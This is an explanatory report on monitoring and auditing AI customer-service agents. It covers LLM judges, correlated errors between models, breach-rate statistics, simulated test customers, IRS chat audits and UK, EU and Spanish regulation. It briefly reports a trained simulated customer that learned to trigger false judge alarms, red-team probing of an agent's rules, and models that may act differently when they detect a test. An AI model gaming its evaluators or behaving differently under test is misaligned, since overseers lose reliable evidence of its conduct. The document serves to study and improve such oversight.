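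Giving the judge the trace may not fully solve this if the judge reads it together with the conversation. *MTVA-Bench*, the voice agent test, warns that when one prompt contains everything, a fluent transcript starts to influence the verdict on whether the agent used its tools correctly. It therefore gives each check only the evidence that check needs. A company could test its own judge by removing the agent's closing message and scoring the conversation again, which is one of the conditions in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026). If Dana's conversation passes with the sentence announcing her refund but fails without it, the judge is relying on that sentence rather than the trace.

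Judges that lack evidence can also be too harsh. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a judge that saw only a customer's goal and the agent's answer had a false-alarm rate of 33%, although its instructions were to report a fault only if the answer itself gave reason to.

Automated judges can also misread customers. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) compared how an LLM judge and people rated interpretations of interview remarks. The judge's ratings followed the broad differences between models but diverged from people's when the remarks were not meant literally. A contact centre judge with this weakness might treat a sarcastic "Wonderful, thanks a lot" as satisfaction.

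### Changes to the prompt or the judge

Small changes in how a company presents material to an automated judge can alter the verdict. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the order of two answers, the judges picked a different winner 55.4% of the time. Random choices would have changed the winner only half the time, so order must have influenced the judges. A scorecard that assesses one conversation at a time avoids this problem, but its results still depend on the prompt's wording, as Nubank found when a longer prompt made its judge more accurate. Text that a customer writes or the agent retrieves during a conversation can also sway the judge.

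A company's scores may also shift when it replaces the model behind its judge. There is little direct evidence on updates. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the model families on a panel of judges changed 18.5% of outcomes, but their judges compared pairs of answers, and the study tested different families rather than successive versions of one model. Based on Sprinklr's results, a company that switched its judge from GPT-4.1 to the more lenient GPT-5 could report a large improvement in an agent that had not changed.

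If the same supplier updates the agent and the judge on the same day, the judge's scores may hide a change in the agent. Suppose the new agent offers goodwill credits more readily, and the new judge is more likely to score them favourably. The average score could stay the same while the agent gives away more money.

To measure how a new judge shifts scores, a company can keep a few hundred old conversations with known answers and score them with both the old and new judges before it switches. If the pass rate on the same conversations rises from 80% to 86%, the difference comes from the judge. The company also needs to record which version produced each score and prevent its supplier from replacing the judge without notice.

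### Whether the agent and the judge share blind spots

A more general argument against using one language model to check another is that models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes. The judge would then accept the agent's wrong answer because it would have given the same one. This argument depends on the models' mistakes overlapping, and on the judge relying on what it learned in training instead of evidence that could correct it.

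The first assumption has strong support. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

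Buying the judge from a different supplier gives only limited protection against shared errors. Kim and colleagues found that, after allowing for accuracy and other factors, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about 2 to 7 percentage points more often than models from different companies. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when their makers and designs differed.

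Adding more judges has limited value for the same reason. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.391. The number of independent judges they are worth is

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18,

which is the same correction that statisticians apply to calls from the same day. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, where fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth about 3.5, so even a unanimous verdict was much weaker evidence than it looked. Fifteen models voting on the Colombian legal questions got 84.3% right, while the best single model got 90.5%. Panels still have some use, since Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five judges reduced self-preference without eliminating it.

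Most of these tests asked about general knowledge or law, whereas both models may never have seen a particular shop's refund rule in training. Without access to the policy, though, both might assume the shop does what most shops do and accept the same plausible but invented rule.

### What the policy and the trace can correct

The second assumption fails when the company gives the judge good evidence. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a case in which a user asked an assistant how much it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not give the cost. A judge that saw only this cautious answer passed it all three times. When the judge also saw the passages, it found a price of $100 to $300 per square foot in them and flagged the answer.

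The researchers then compared three judges, the most expensive of which cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, where guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source material and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. This suggests that a company should spend on giving judges the source material before it spends on a better model.

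*VAmoS Bench* (2026) tested a bank's voice agents, a case closer to a contact centre. The agents were required to offer to freeze a lost or stolen card before replacing it. When callers demanded a replacement without a freeze, the agents followed this procedure on only 1 of 33 calls. The agents tested shared this fault, but a judge that read the tool calls alongside the conversation could still detect it.

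In another of Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak's tests, giving the judge a plausible but wrong document raised its false complaints from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. An out-of-date refund policy could have a similar effect. More evidence does not always help much, since the most relevant 11% of the source preserved 98% of the judge's ability to find errors.

Even the best-informed judges in the main comparison fell well short of perfect. The balanced accuracy figures don't show whether their remaining errors matched those of the model that wrote the answers, though some probably did. If a policy allows returns "within 30 days", the agent and the judge may both count from the day of purchase when the company meant the day of delivery. Giving both the same ambiguous sentence would not correct this, so someone at the company has to write down which day counts.

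A judge's systematic errors do more damage when a system acts on its verdicts. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak had a model revise its answers using feedback from a judge that could not see the task. The share of requirements the answers met fell from 84% to 70%. When the researchers told the model to revise without giving it feedback, the share rose to 87%. A company that rewrites its agent's instructions after every bad score could make the agent worse in the same way.

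Some apparent blind spots arise because the final quality check ignores what the automated judge records. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In 100 test conversations, human reviewers confirmed 23 defects and the automatic quality check flagged none. Yet in a set of 220 conversations, the judge had written notes about suspected faults in 125. Of these notes, 114 concerned the customer's basket or the confirmation of the order, and the judge filed 113 of them under "brand voice" because the scorecard had no suitable category. Some of the notes may have been wrong, but a better model would not have fixed the problem, because the final check used neither the notes nor the judge's scores and failed a conversation only if the agent broke down or missed a fixed requirement.

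### Human evaluators have biases too

Human reviewers may be no better than automated judges. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues describe manual review as inconsistent and prone to bias, and the IRS's offices passed far more of their own calls than outside reviewers did. Human evaluators also get tired, unlike models. The Observe.AI study can't show whether people or models are more biased, because people did not score its altered transcripts.

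People's errors may be less alike than those of AI models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on human forecasters. If the same is true of contact centre evaluators, the different leanings of 20 people will partly cancel out, whereas a single automated judge applies one leaning to every conversation. This advantage disappears if the evaluators all follow the same mistaken rule.

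An automated judge's biases are easier to measure than a human evaluator's. A company can run thousands of altered transcripts through the judge overnight, then reword its questions and test it again. A human evaluator who heard the same call twice with a different name would probably notice. People are still useful for checking the judge, because an evaluator who makes different mistakes may catch one that the agent and the judge share.

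## Combining automated scores, human review and test conversations

A company that uses human evaluators to check its automated judge has to decide which conversations to give them. If it chooses the ones the judge has flagged, and breaches are rare, most of the conversations they review will contain no breach.

### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose an AI agent handles 1,000,000 conversations in a month, and 1,000 of them contain a breach. A judge reads them all, flagging 90% of the breaches (its sensitivity) and passing 98% of the sound conversations (its specificity). It flags 900 real breaches and raises 19,980 false alarms among the other 999,000 conversations, so only 4.3% of its 20,880 flags are real.

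Evaluators would still find breaches far more often among the flags than in a random sample, in about one conversation in 23 compared with one in 1,000. But at the pace of Sprinklr's evaluators, who reviewed 10 to 15 detailed cases a day, reviewing every flag would take between 1,400 and 2,100 working days. Checking a flag is quicker than a detailed review because the evaluator has only one question to answer. At five minutes each, the flags would take 1,740 hours, or the whole month for about 15 people who each review for six hours a day.

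Even a judge that caught all 1,000 breaches would only raise the share of flags that are real from 4.3% to 4.8%. For half the flags to be real, the judge's specificity would have to reach about 99.91%.

The same arithmetic applies when the image-sharing site Pinterest estimates what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) therefore tune their model's prompts mainly to reduce false alarms, while keeping sensitivity above a set minimum.

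Specificity may be lower than 98%. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of AI agents with memory, a judge caught 61 of 62 confidentiality violations but wrongly flagged 95 of 793 sound cases, a specificity of 88%. At that rate, a million conversations would produce about 120,000 false alarms. When the judge checked for actions the agent had no authority to take, its specificity was about 97%.

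A second check can reduce the number of flags. If another judge were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the first's, it would keep 810 of the real breaches and about 400 of the false alarms, so two-thirds of the remaining flags would be real. Language models share many of their errors, so the gain would be smaller. Where the company's records can settle the question, a software check is more likely than a second model to make different mistakes from the first.

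### Correcting the estimated rate

A manager who wants only the breach rate does not need to know which flags are real. But the judge flags 2.088% of conversations, and reporting that as the breach rate would overstate it about 21 times. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and they use the Rogan-Gladen correction:

estimated rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

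In the example, this is (0.02088 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.00088 / 0.88, or exactly 0.1%. But the company has to estimate the judge's specificity, and a tiny error in that estimate ruins the result. The table shows the corrected rate when the estimate is slightly wrong. The last column is for a common fault, such as an unresolved issue, that the judge detects equally well.

| Specificity the company assumes | Breach with a true rate of 0.1% | Fault with a true rate of 20% |
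|---|---|---|
| 97.9% | −0.01% | 19.9% |
| 98.0% (correct) | 0.10% | 20.0% |
| 98.1% | 0.21% | 20.1% |

Evaluators would have to score about 75,000 fault-free conversations to measure the specificity to within 0.1 percentage points. The correction therefore works well for common faults but badly for rare breaches.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval for the corrected rate that includes uncertainty about the judge's accuracy. They also work out when the corrected rate is more precise than an estimate based only on the conversations the company's evaluators score. By their formula, a judge with 90% sensitivity and specificity improves precision only if the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. At 98% for both, the range widens to about 2% to 98%, which still excludes a breach that occurs once in a thousand conversations.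 None of the seven judges they tested on people's preferences between chatbot answers was accurate enough to beat human scoring alone, although GPT-4.1-mini was on another set of answers.

Prediction-powered inference starts with the judge's average over all conversations, then adds the average difference between human and judge scores on a random sample that both have scored. Suppose the judge flags unresolved issues in 19.6% of a million conversations. In a random sample of 400, it flags 80 and the evaluators find 84. The judge's rate is 1 percentage point too low on the sample, so the corrected estimate is 20.6%.

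*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives formulas for the precision of this method. By these formulas, the margin of error in the example is about 1.9 points, compared with 3.9 for the 400 human scores alone. Without the judge, evaluators would have to score nearly 1,800 conversations to reach the same margin.

For the rare breach, the same method makes the estimate less precise. Scoring 4,000 random conversations by hand gives a margin of error of about 0.1 percentage points. Adding the judge widens it to more than 0.4, because the judge's false alarms vary more from sample to sample than the breaches do. A refined version, PPI++, avoids this by giving an uninformative judge less weight, but here the judge then adds only as much precision as about 160 more human reviews.

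The choice between the two corrections depends on where the human-scored conversations come from. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan-Gladen when the human-scored conversations are a random sample of those being assessed. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference can be biased when the sample is not random, for example because the company has filled its test set with known breaches. Rogan-Gladen remains valid with such a test set, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same there as in live conversations.

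An automated judge's error rates may change when the company changes its agent. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured a judge's accuracy on biology answers by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. The same judge scored 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. Correcting both models' results with error rates measured on only one of them could make the better model look worse. A company that updates its agent should therefore have evaluators score some of the new version's conversations before comparing it with the old one.

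At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues report the uncorrected figure until the judge's false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the rate the judge reports, and then apply the correction. The judge in the million-conversation example is far past that point, since its false-alarm rate is 2% and it reports 2.088%. Pinterest also treats a sudden rise in violations as suspect until it has relabelled the sample and experts have checked the items that influenced the figure most.

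### Reading what the judge passed

If evaluators review only flagged conversations, they can measure how many flags are wrong but learn nothing about the breaches the judge missed. In the example, the judge missed 100 breaches among the 979,120 conversations it passed, but it could have missed 1,000 and produced almost the same set of flags.

Evaluators who read 4,000 randomly chosen passed conversations have only about a one in three chance of finding a breach that the judge missed. If they find none, by the rule of three, there could still be up to about 730 missed breaches. The company could then say that the judge probably catches more than about 55% of breaches, but not that it catches 90%.

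Evaluators have a better chance of finding missed breaches if they read more of the conversations where breaches are more likely. Suppose the agent changed an account in 100,000 of the passed conversations, and 80 of the 100 missed breaches are among them. Reading a random 4,000 of those 100,000 conversations gives a 96% chance of finding at least one breach.

Pinterest uses risk scores in a similar way. Riskier content is more likely to enter its sample, but every item has some chance of selection, and the estimate corrects for the unequal chances. For three kinds of violation, this raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. Too much weighting, however, makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, moderate weighting narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, but extreme weighting made it nearly three times as wide as it was under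 moderate weighting.

A simpler design is usually enough for estimating an average. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, grouped AI answers by the judge's score, drew a random sample from each group in proportion to its size, and combined the human scores. With ten groups, the best further correction of the kind they tested reduced the average squared error by only 1% to 5%. Sampling some groups more heavily sometimes helped much more, but it made the estimate worse when the judge was confident about answers that people scored very differently. A company that rarely samples the conversations its judge confidently passes runs the same risk.

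### Test calls at the IRS

Reviewers can also create rare situations instead of waiting for them. In 1988, the IRS set up a central team that called its tax law helpline with invented questions and scored the answers. Congress's auditors checked the programme the following year by scoring 577 randomly chosen test calls themselves. They found 67.2% of the answers accurate, while the IRS reported 62.8% for all 14,876 calls, according to GAO's *Tax Administration* (1990). The auditors' margin of error was about 4 points, so chance could explain much of the gap. But the two also disagreed about what counted as a correct answer, even though the questions had been written in advance. The auditors rejected a scoring revision that raised the IRS's accuracy rate, though they concluded that the IRS had run the tests fairly.

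The IRS began reviewing real calls centrally in 1997, partly because the questions in its test calls were artificial. Rosage describes two other weaknesses of the test calls in *The Evolution of IRS Telephone Quality Measures*. Testers could ask only about tax law, since most other questions required a real taxpayer's records. Staff also learned to recognise the testers, even though the questions changed from time to time.

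Regulators still use test calls. The agency that runs Medicare makes them to insurers to check, among other things, whether they provide interpreters. The insurer Humana sued over its quality ratings, and the government's *Defendants Appendix re Cross Motion for Summary Judgment and Motion to Dismiss* (2025) reproduced an earlier request in which Humana sought higher ratings and argued that the agency had wrongly evaluated three test calls. When so few calls can affect a rating, a mistake in scoring one of them matters a great deal.

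### Testing an agent before customers use it

Test calls suit AI agents better than they suited the IRS's staff. A company can create fictitious customers with complete accounts, so the tests can cover refunds and cancellations as well as general questions. It can also repeat the tests thousands of times before each release, which is more than a human team could handle.

Test conversations solve much of the problem with rare topics such as bereavement fares, because a company can run 300 of them on one topic in an afternoon. If the agent gives the right rule every time, its failure rate on such tests is probably below 1%. The wording and circumstances should vary, or the company will have tested only one version of the question.

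Scripted tests find only the faults their writers anticipate. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built a flight-booking agent with 20 rules and compared several ways of making it break them. A scripted set of conversations exposed violations of one rule. A language model playing the customer exposed violations of seven. A smaller model that the researchers trained for the purpose exposed violations of 11 or 12, depending on how they scored the conversations.

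During training, the simulated customer earned full credit the first time it exposed a violation in a conversation, half credit the second time and nothing after that, so it gained little by repeating one trick. It also lost credit for messages that did not sound like a customer's. In one conversation, the simulated customer asked for a flight without giving a departure city. The agent asked for the city, but it had also run a search without that required detail, an error visible only in the trace.

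The method left most of the rules about bookings and cancellations untested, because more than 90% of the agent's tool calls were searches and it rarely booked anything. By completing bookings, a cooperative simulated customer exposed a violation of one booking rule that the trained model had missed. A company's tests should therefore include ordinary customers who finish what they came to do. Scripts are also useful, since they exposed violations of as many rules as the trained model did when an expert had specified what would trigger each one.

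Mishra and colleagues' results also show the risk of using a judge to score the tests. Two people labelled 208 cases with near-perfect agreement, but the judge matched their labels on only 39.6%. Every time the judge reported that the agent had failed to get a customer's confirmation, it was wrong. Under one training method, these reports rose from 133 to 302 and a software check confirmed none of them, so the simulated customer had learned to trigger false alarms. Checking tool calls and the final state of the database, as τ-bench does, avoids much of this problem.

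### How far to trust simulated customers

Simulated customers tend to make the agent's work too easy. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that agents succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. A simulated customer often starts with a full name, email address and order number, while a real one may say only that they need help with a return. Simulated customers also cooperate when the agent makes mistakes, and they rarely get angry.

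Simulated customers can make an agent look worse as well as better than it is. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria attempted τ-bench's shop tasks. Compared with these people, simulated customers made the agent look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. They also exposed different failures, and they were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American English and Indian English. Using a different model to play the customer changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points.

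A company can make its tests more realistic by basing them on the opening messages of real conversations, including vague and angry ones. It should use these tests to find faults and compare versions of the agent, but should still estimate the live breach rate from live conversations. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) warns that a model may behave differently if it detects a test, although research cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) found little change in the behaviour of reasoning models that said they were being tested.

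### Complaints, repeat contacts and account records

Customers sometimes find faults that no one thought to test for, as they did with Cursor's invented login policy. Complaints are especially useful for finding faults that affect many customers. Suppose one in ten customers who receive a wrong answer complains. If the agent misinforms all 40 people who ask about bereavement fares in a month, the chance of at least one complaint is about 98.5%. A single complaint is enough to reveal the fault if somebody traces it back to the agent.

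At the same complaint rate, 90% of isolated breaches would go unreported, and complaints can arrive late. Moffatt had no reason to complain until Air Canada refused the refund. If the agent gives a customer's records to someone else, the customer may never find out. The number of complaints is also a poor measure of the breach rate. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between confirmed user reports and the violations their sampling measured.

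Repeat contacts reveal some of the failures that customers do not formally complain about, but the company has to count them over a long enough period. Dana's agent promised her refund within two days, so a centre that treats an issue as resolved after 24 hours without another contact would count hers as a success. If customers who ask about refunds come back more often after an update to the agent, evaluators can read those conversations first. Some customers give up instead of calling again, so a low repeat rate is weaker evidence of success than a high rate is of failure.

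Account records are the best check on whether the agent did what it promised. Software can match every refund, cancellation or handover the agent announced with the corresponding record. It can check the same day whether the agent issued a refund, and again after the usual processing time whether the money arrived. The company first needs a search or a judge to find the promises, and any that it misses will go unchecked.

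The software should also work backwards from each account change to find the customer's request and the identity check. This can catch a change that the agent never mentioned. Matching records will not catch wrong advice that leads to no transaction. It can also miss a change to the wrong customer's account, because the record matches what the agent promised.

The breaches found this way can be used to test the judge independently of its own flags. If account records reveal 60 breaches and the judge had flagged 45 of them, its sensitivity to this kind of breach is about 75%, with a margin of error of 11 points. It may be better or worse at detecting other kinds.

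### A design for the million conversations

The table shows one way to combine these methods for the example's million conversations. The review numbers are illustrative, and a company would adjust them to its own risks.

| Layer | Amount | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test conversations before each release | 300 on each of 100 risky situations | Faults that recur in known situations | Situations nobody thought of |
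| Software checks against records | All conversations | Missing refunds, changes without an identity check | Wrong advice |
| Judge with the policy and the trace | All conversations | Misstated rules, missed handovers | Errors it shares with the agent |
| Human review of flags | 4,000 at random | Real breaches, and causes of false alarms | Breaches among the other flags |
| Human review of passed conversations | 4,000 at random | Common kinds of breach that the judge misses | Very rare breaches |
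| Human review by topic | 5 on each of 200 rare topics | Wrong answers given to everyone who asks | Occasional errors |
| Complaints and repeat contacts | Every customer who returns | Faults that no check covers | Harm that customers do not notice |

If a flag takes five minutes to check and any other conversation takes ten, the human reviews take about 1,170 hours, or a month's work for about ten people each reviewing for six hours a day.

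The 4,000 flagged conversations would contain about 172 real breaches, compared with about 8 in a random sample of 8,000 from the whole million. From the 172, the company can estimate that the judge flagged about 900 real breaches, give or take 120. If the evaluators also find no breaches in the 4,000 passed conversations, the total across the million is probably between about 800 and 1,700. This estimate excludes the reviews by topic because they deliberately over-represent rare topics.

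That leaves about 730 real breaches among the 16,880 unread flags. Random selection is the right way to estimate the rate, but it is not good enough for breaches such as the disclosure of a customer's records. Evaluators should read every flag of that kind, even if the company has to pay for more reviews.

For other breaches, the confirmed cases help to find the rest. If 30 of the 172 involve the same misread refund rule, the company can search all million conversations for that situation, correct the affected accounts and contact the customers. False alarms can also share a cause. If half of them come from the judge misreading one instruction, rewriting it removes nearly 10,000 flags. The company should test the new wording on conversations that were not used to write it, in case the judge now misses real breaches.

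The company also needs to know which versions of the agent and the judge produced each result. At Lowe's, Kumar and colleagues store the judge's model, the prompt version and the settings with every score. A company that also stores the agent's version can tell whether a fault began with an update, and which conversations to score again when it changes the judge. It can turn each confirmed breach into a test conversation that the agent has to pass before the next release.

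## Independence: when internal monitoring counts as an audit

A company that stores its AI agent's conversations, the judge's scores and the results of its tests has much of what an auditor would ask for. But the scoring and testing count as an audit only if the people who did them were independent and someone else can verify their findings.

### What makes a check an audit

ERA's *Audit*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency, uses an international standard's definition of an audit as a systematic, independent process of gathering evidence and judging it objectively against set criteria. Under ERA's *Audit evidence*, the evidence must be relevant to those criteria and verifiable. Internal audits count, so a company can audit itself if its auditors are independent of the work they check.

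In a contact centre, an audit means that the criteria are in writing, the company has preserved the evidence, the checker does not answer to the people under review, and someone else could repeat the findings from the same evidence. By contrast, the people who run a service monitor it so that they can fix problems quickly, and coaching is meant to help one employee improve.

Ordinary QA usually has written criteria in a scorecard, but the company wrote them, and a regulator applies the law. An auditor would have to compare the scorecard with the law before relying on any score.

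Internal monitoring may not preserve all the evidence an auditor needs. The IRS soon deletes the calls it has not reviewed. An auditor who arrives a year later can still check the average from the randomly chosen calls it kept, but cannot search the deleted calls for a newly discovered fault.

Most commercial QA is weakest on independence, because supervisors often do some of the scoring. GAO's *Chapter 3* sets a stricter standard for US government auditors, emphasising the independence of both the auditor and the auditor's organisation. A fair-minded evaluator would still not meet this standard if the head of their department were accountable for the scores.

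A finding is repeatable only if a second person can reach it from the conversation, the policy and the trace. Running the judge again is not enough, because it would repeat its systematic errors.

### When one vendor supplies both the agent and the judge

Accountants call the risk of checking your own work a self-review threat. *Be Prepared Yellow Book Redlines Are Here*, from Virginia's society of accountants (VSCPA), explains how US government auditing standards treat it. If auditors prepared a client's financial statements in full from its records, the threat automatically counts as significant, and they need a safeguard such as a second reviewer. The client must also have the skill to oversee the work, but this does not count as a safeguard.

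A capable contact centre manager is not a sufficient safeguard when one vendor supplies both the AI agent and the judge that scores it. A lenient judge makes the vendor's agent look better and the contract easier to renew. Even an honest vendor's engineers may have misread the refund policy and built the same mistake into both products, in which case the judge would probably miss the agent's error.

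The company can act as the second reviewer by having its evaluators score a random sample from its own list of conversations without seeing the judge's verdicts. If the judge passes 95% of the sample and the evaluators pass 80%, the company needs to find out why before it uses the judge's scores. It also needs its own copy of the logs, or the vendor will control both the logs and the scores.

Buying the judge from another supplier removes the commercial conflict, but not the errors that models share. Some vendors now advertise their independence. The Agile Brand Guide's *Cyara Launches Agentic CX Trust Platform to Provide Independent Proof of Quality* (2026) carries a November announcement in which Cyara, a testing company, promises independent proof of quality for every live conversation. This is a marketing claim. Even if Cyara has no stake in the agent, its customer is the company under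 review, so an outsider would want to know who chose the criteria and whether that customer can withhold bad results.

### An audit of the IRS's chat services

The IRS has run telephone QA for decades but did not apply the same discipline to chat. According to TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (June 2026), the agency had not assessed the accuracy or effectiveness of the chat services in its collection branch, which deals with unpaid balances and missing tax returns. It had no performance measures for them either, yet it made the branch's live chat with staff permanent in June 2025.

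The auditors tested the branch's automated chatbot in March 2025. They followed 206 paths through its menus and found 29 responses that needed improvement, such as a broken link or a tax form with no instructions. They also typed 53 keywords or questions into its search box, and 44 got no answer or an inadequate one. "Debit Card" returned the opening menu, and some terms returned programming code.

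TIGTA does not explain how it chose the 53 terms or how often taxpayers used them, so the result does not show that the chatbot failed 83% of the people who typed something.

The results also provide little evidence about language models. The chatbot appears to match keywords, and IRS officials told the auditors that it answers questions on preset topics and uses no generative AI. That makes it easier to audit than an AI agent, which may answer the same question differently the next time.

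At the end of a session, the IRS chatbot asked two survey questions, then thanked users and told them the IRS was collecting their answers to improve its service. Officials told the auditors that they neither collected nor reviewed those answers. Live chat had not offered a survey since September 2022.

The branch's statistics were unreliable too. One report showed an employee handling 603 live chats at once, although the system allowed three. IRS officials thought that staff had left finished chats open, which distorted the calculation. The reports for 2023 and 2024 contained 613,056 chats but 635,684 codes for how chats had ended.

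Managers reviewed one live chat per employee each month, and the results did not count towards anyone's appraisal. TIGTA compared the chat transcripts of 40 employees and found that 24 had worked on several chats at once, which a manager who read one transcript would not have noticed. Twelve of the 24 had worked on another chat while they had one open with a taxpayer whose identity had been verified, which increases the risk of sending tax details to the wrong person.

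TIGTA's work fits the definition of an audit well. TIGTA is independent of IRS management, and its report names the laws and standards it applied and explains how it selected the 40 employees. The report also states that they were not a statistical sample, so the finding that 60% of them handled several chats at once cannot be generalised to all staff.

The IRS agreed with all nine of TIGTA's recommendations, which included checking the accuracy of its chat data and setting numerical measures of how well the services work, but on both of these it promised only to examine the options and make recommendations. It reported that it had fixed the chatbot's broken links and inadequate answers, and had asked its vendor to add a search box to the Spanish version. TIGTA (2026) lists the chatbot recommendation as open.

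The Taxpayer Advocate Service, an office within the IRS that represents taxpayers, wanted a broader measure. Its report, *The IRS Does Not Accurately Measure the Quality of Telephone Service*, asked the IRS to measure the quality of its chatbots and voicebots, including whether they resolved the taxpayer's issue. The IRS replied that it already surveyed users on whether they were satisfied, found the bot easy to use and got help with their issue. The advocate answered that satisfaction surveys would not show why conversations failed. The IRS's reply seems inconsistent with what officials told TIGTA about the collection chatbot, unless the IRS was describing other bots.

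### What the law requires of a company that uses an AI agent

Under *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from the UK's consumer regulator, the CMA, a company is as responsible for an AI agent's actions as for an employee's, even if another firm supplied the agent. The CMA says someone with appropriate experience should regularly review the agent's conversations and check, for example, that its refund decisions reflect the right time limits and amounts. The guidance does not specify a number of reviews or call for an outside audit. Companies that break consumer law risk fines of up to 10% of their worldwide turnover.

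The FCA's *SYSC 10A Recording telephone conversations and electronic communications* requires UK investment firms to record calls and keep messages about certain transactions. Firms must keep these records for five years, or up to seven if the regulator asks, and monitor them periodically according to risk. The rule derives from MiFID, the EU's directive on investment services.

The investment rule covers conversations on equipment that the firm provides to "an employee or contractor", or allows them to use. An AI agent is neither, so it is unclear whether the rule covers a call that no person handles, although the same chapter requires firms' recording arrangements to be technology-neutral. FCA's *CMCOB 2.3 Recording and retention of telephone calls and electronic communications* (2019) requires claims management firms, which pursue compensation for customers, to record all calls with a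 customer about a claim. It therefore applies whether a person or an AI agent speaks for the firm. Firms must keep the recordings for at least 12 months after the matter ends.

FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, says in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) that the rules for brokerage firms apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. It requires each firm to have a supervisory system suited to its business. It suggests, but does not require, that firms store prompts and outputs, track which model version they used and when, and have people check the results. It also warns that an agent's decisions can be hard to trace when the agent works through many steps.

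The EU's AI Act separates providers, which develop an AI system or put one into service under their own name, from deployers, which use one. A contact centre that buys an AI agent is usually a deployer, but one that builds its own may also be a provider. Most of the duties on deployers concern high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers of these systems to assign competent people to oversee them, to monitor how they work, and to keep the logs under their control for at least six months unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial firms can meet the monitoring duty by following their sector's governance rules. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 as the start dates for these duties, depending on the type of system.

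An AI agent that answers questions about deliveries is unlikely to be high-risk, while one that decides who gets a loan probably would be. For ordinary customer service agents, the more relevant duty is that the provider must make sure people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* and the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Interaktivni sistemi UI, ki so v neposredni interakciji s fizičnimi osebami* both apply this duty to AI agents.

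Article 16, as given in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, also requires providers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system and keep documentation. Companies that build general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act, and they could meet all of them without anyone learning whether a shop's agent follows the shop's refund policy.

### Spain's compulsory audit

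Spain's Law 10/2025 (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2025) goes further. It requires large companies that sell to consumers, and providers of basic services such as energy, water and transport, to evaluate their customer service every year, publish the documentation and keep it for five years. They must also hire an accredited outside firm for an annual audit, although some smaller companies can do both every two years. Financial firms are exempt from these evaluation and audit rules. The law took effect on 28 December 2025 and gives companies twelve months to adapt, according to Cuatrecasas' *Publication of the Customer Service Act* (2025).

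A chatbot must let the customer ask for a person at any point, and the company must answer 95% of these requests within an average of three minutes. The auditor checks that the company has a proper system for measuring its performance and that each measurement is within 5% of the true value. For example, if a company answers 80% of calls on time, its published figure must be between 76% and 84%.

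A random sample of about 400 calls would be enough for that at 95% confidence. But to apply the same tolerance to a breach that occurs once in a thousand conversations, the company would need a sample of about 1.5 million. The law does not require this. Its numerical targets are about access and speed, so a company could pass the audit with accurate waiting times even if its AI agent misstates the refund rule.

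### What an outside auditor needs

To judge the AI agent's conduct, an auditor needs the evidence in the table.

| Evidence | What the auditor can check with it |
|---|---|
| A list of all conversations, including dropped ones | Whether the company left any out |
| Transcripts, and audio for phone calls | What the customer and the agent said |
| Traces and account records | Whether the agent did what it promised, for the right customer |
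| Version history of the agent, its instructions and its tools | When a fault began and whom it could have affected |
| Policy texts in force on the day | Whether an answer was correct when the agent gave it |
| The judge's prompts, versions and verdicts | What counted as a failure, and whether that changed |
| Samples scored by people, and how the company chose them | How often the judge is wrong |

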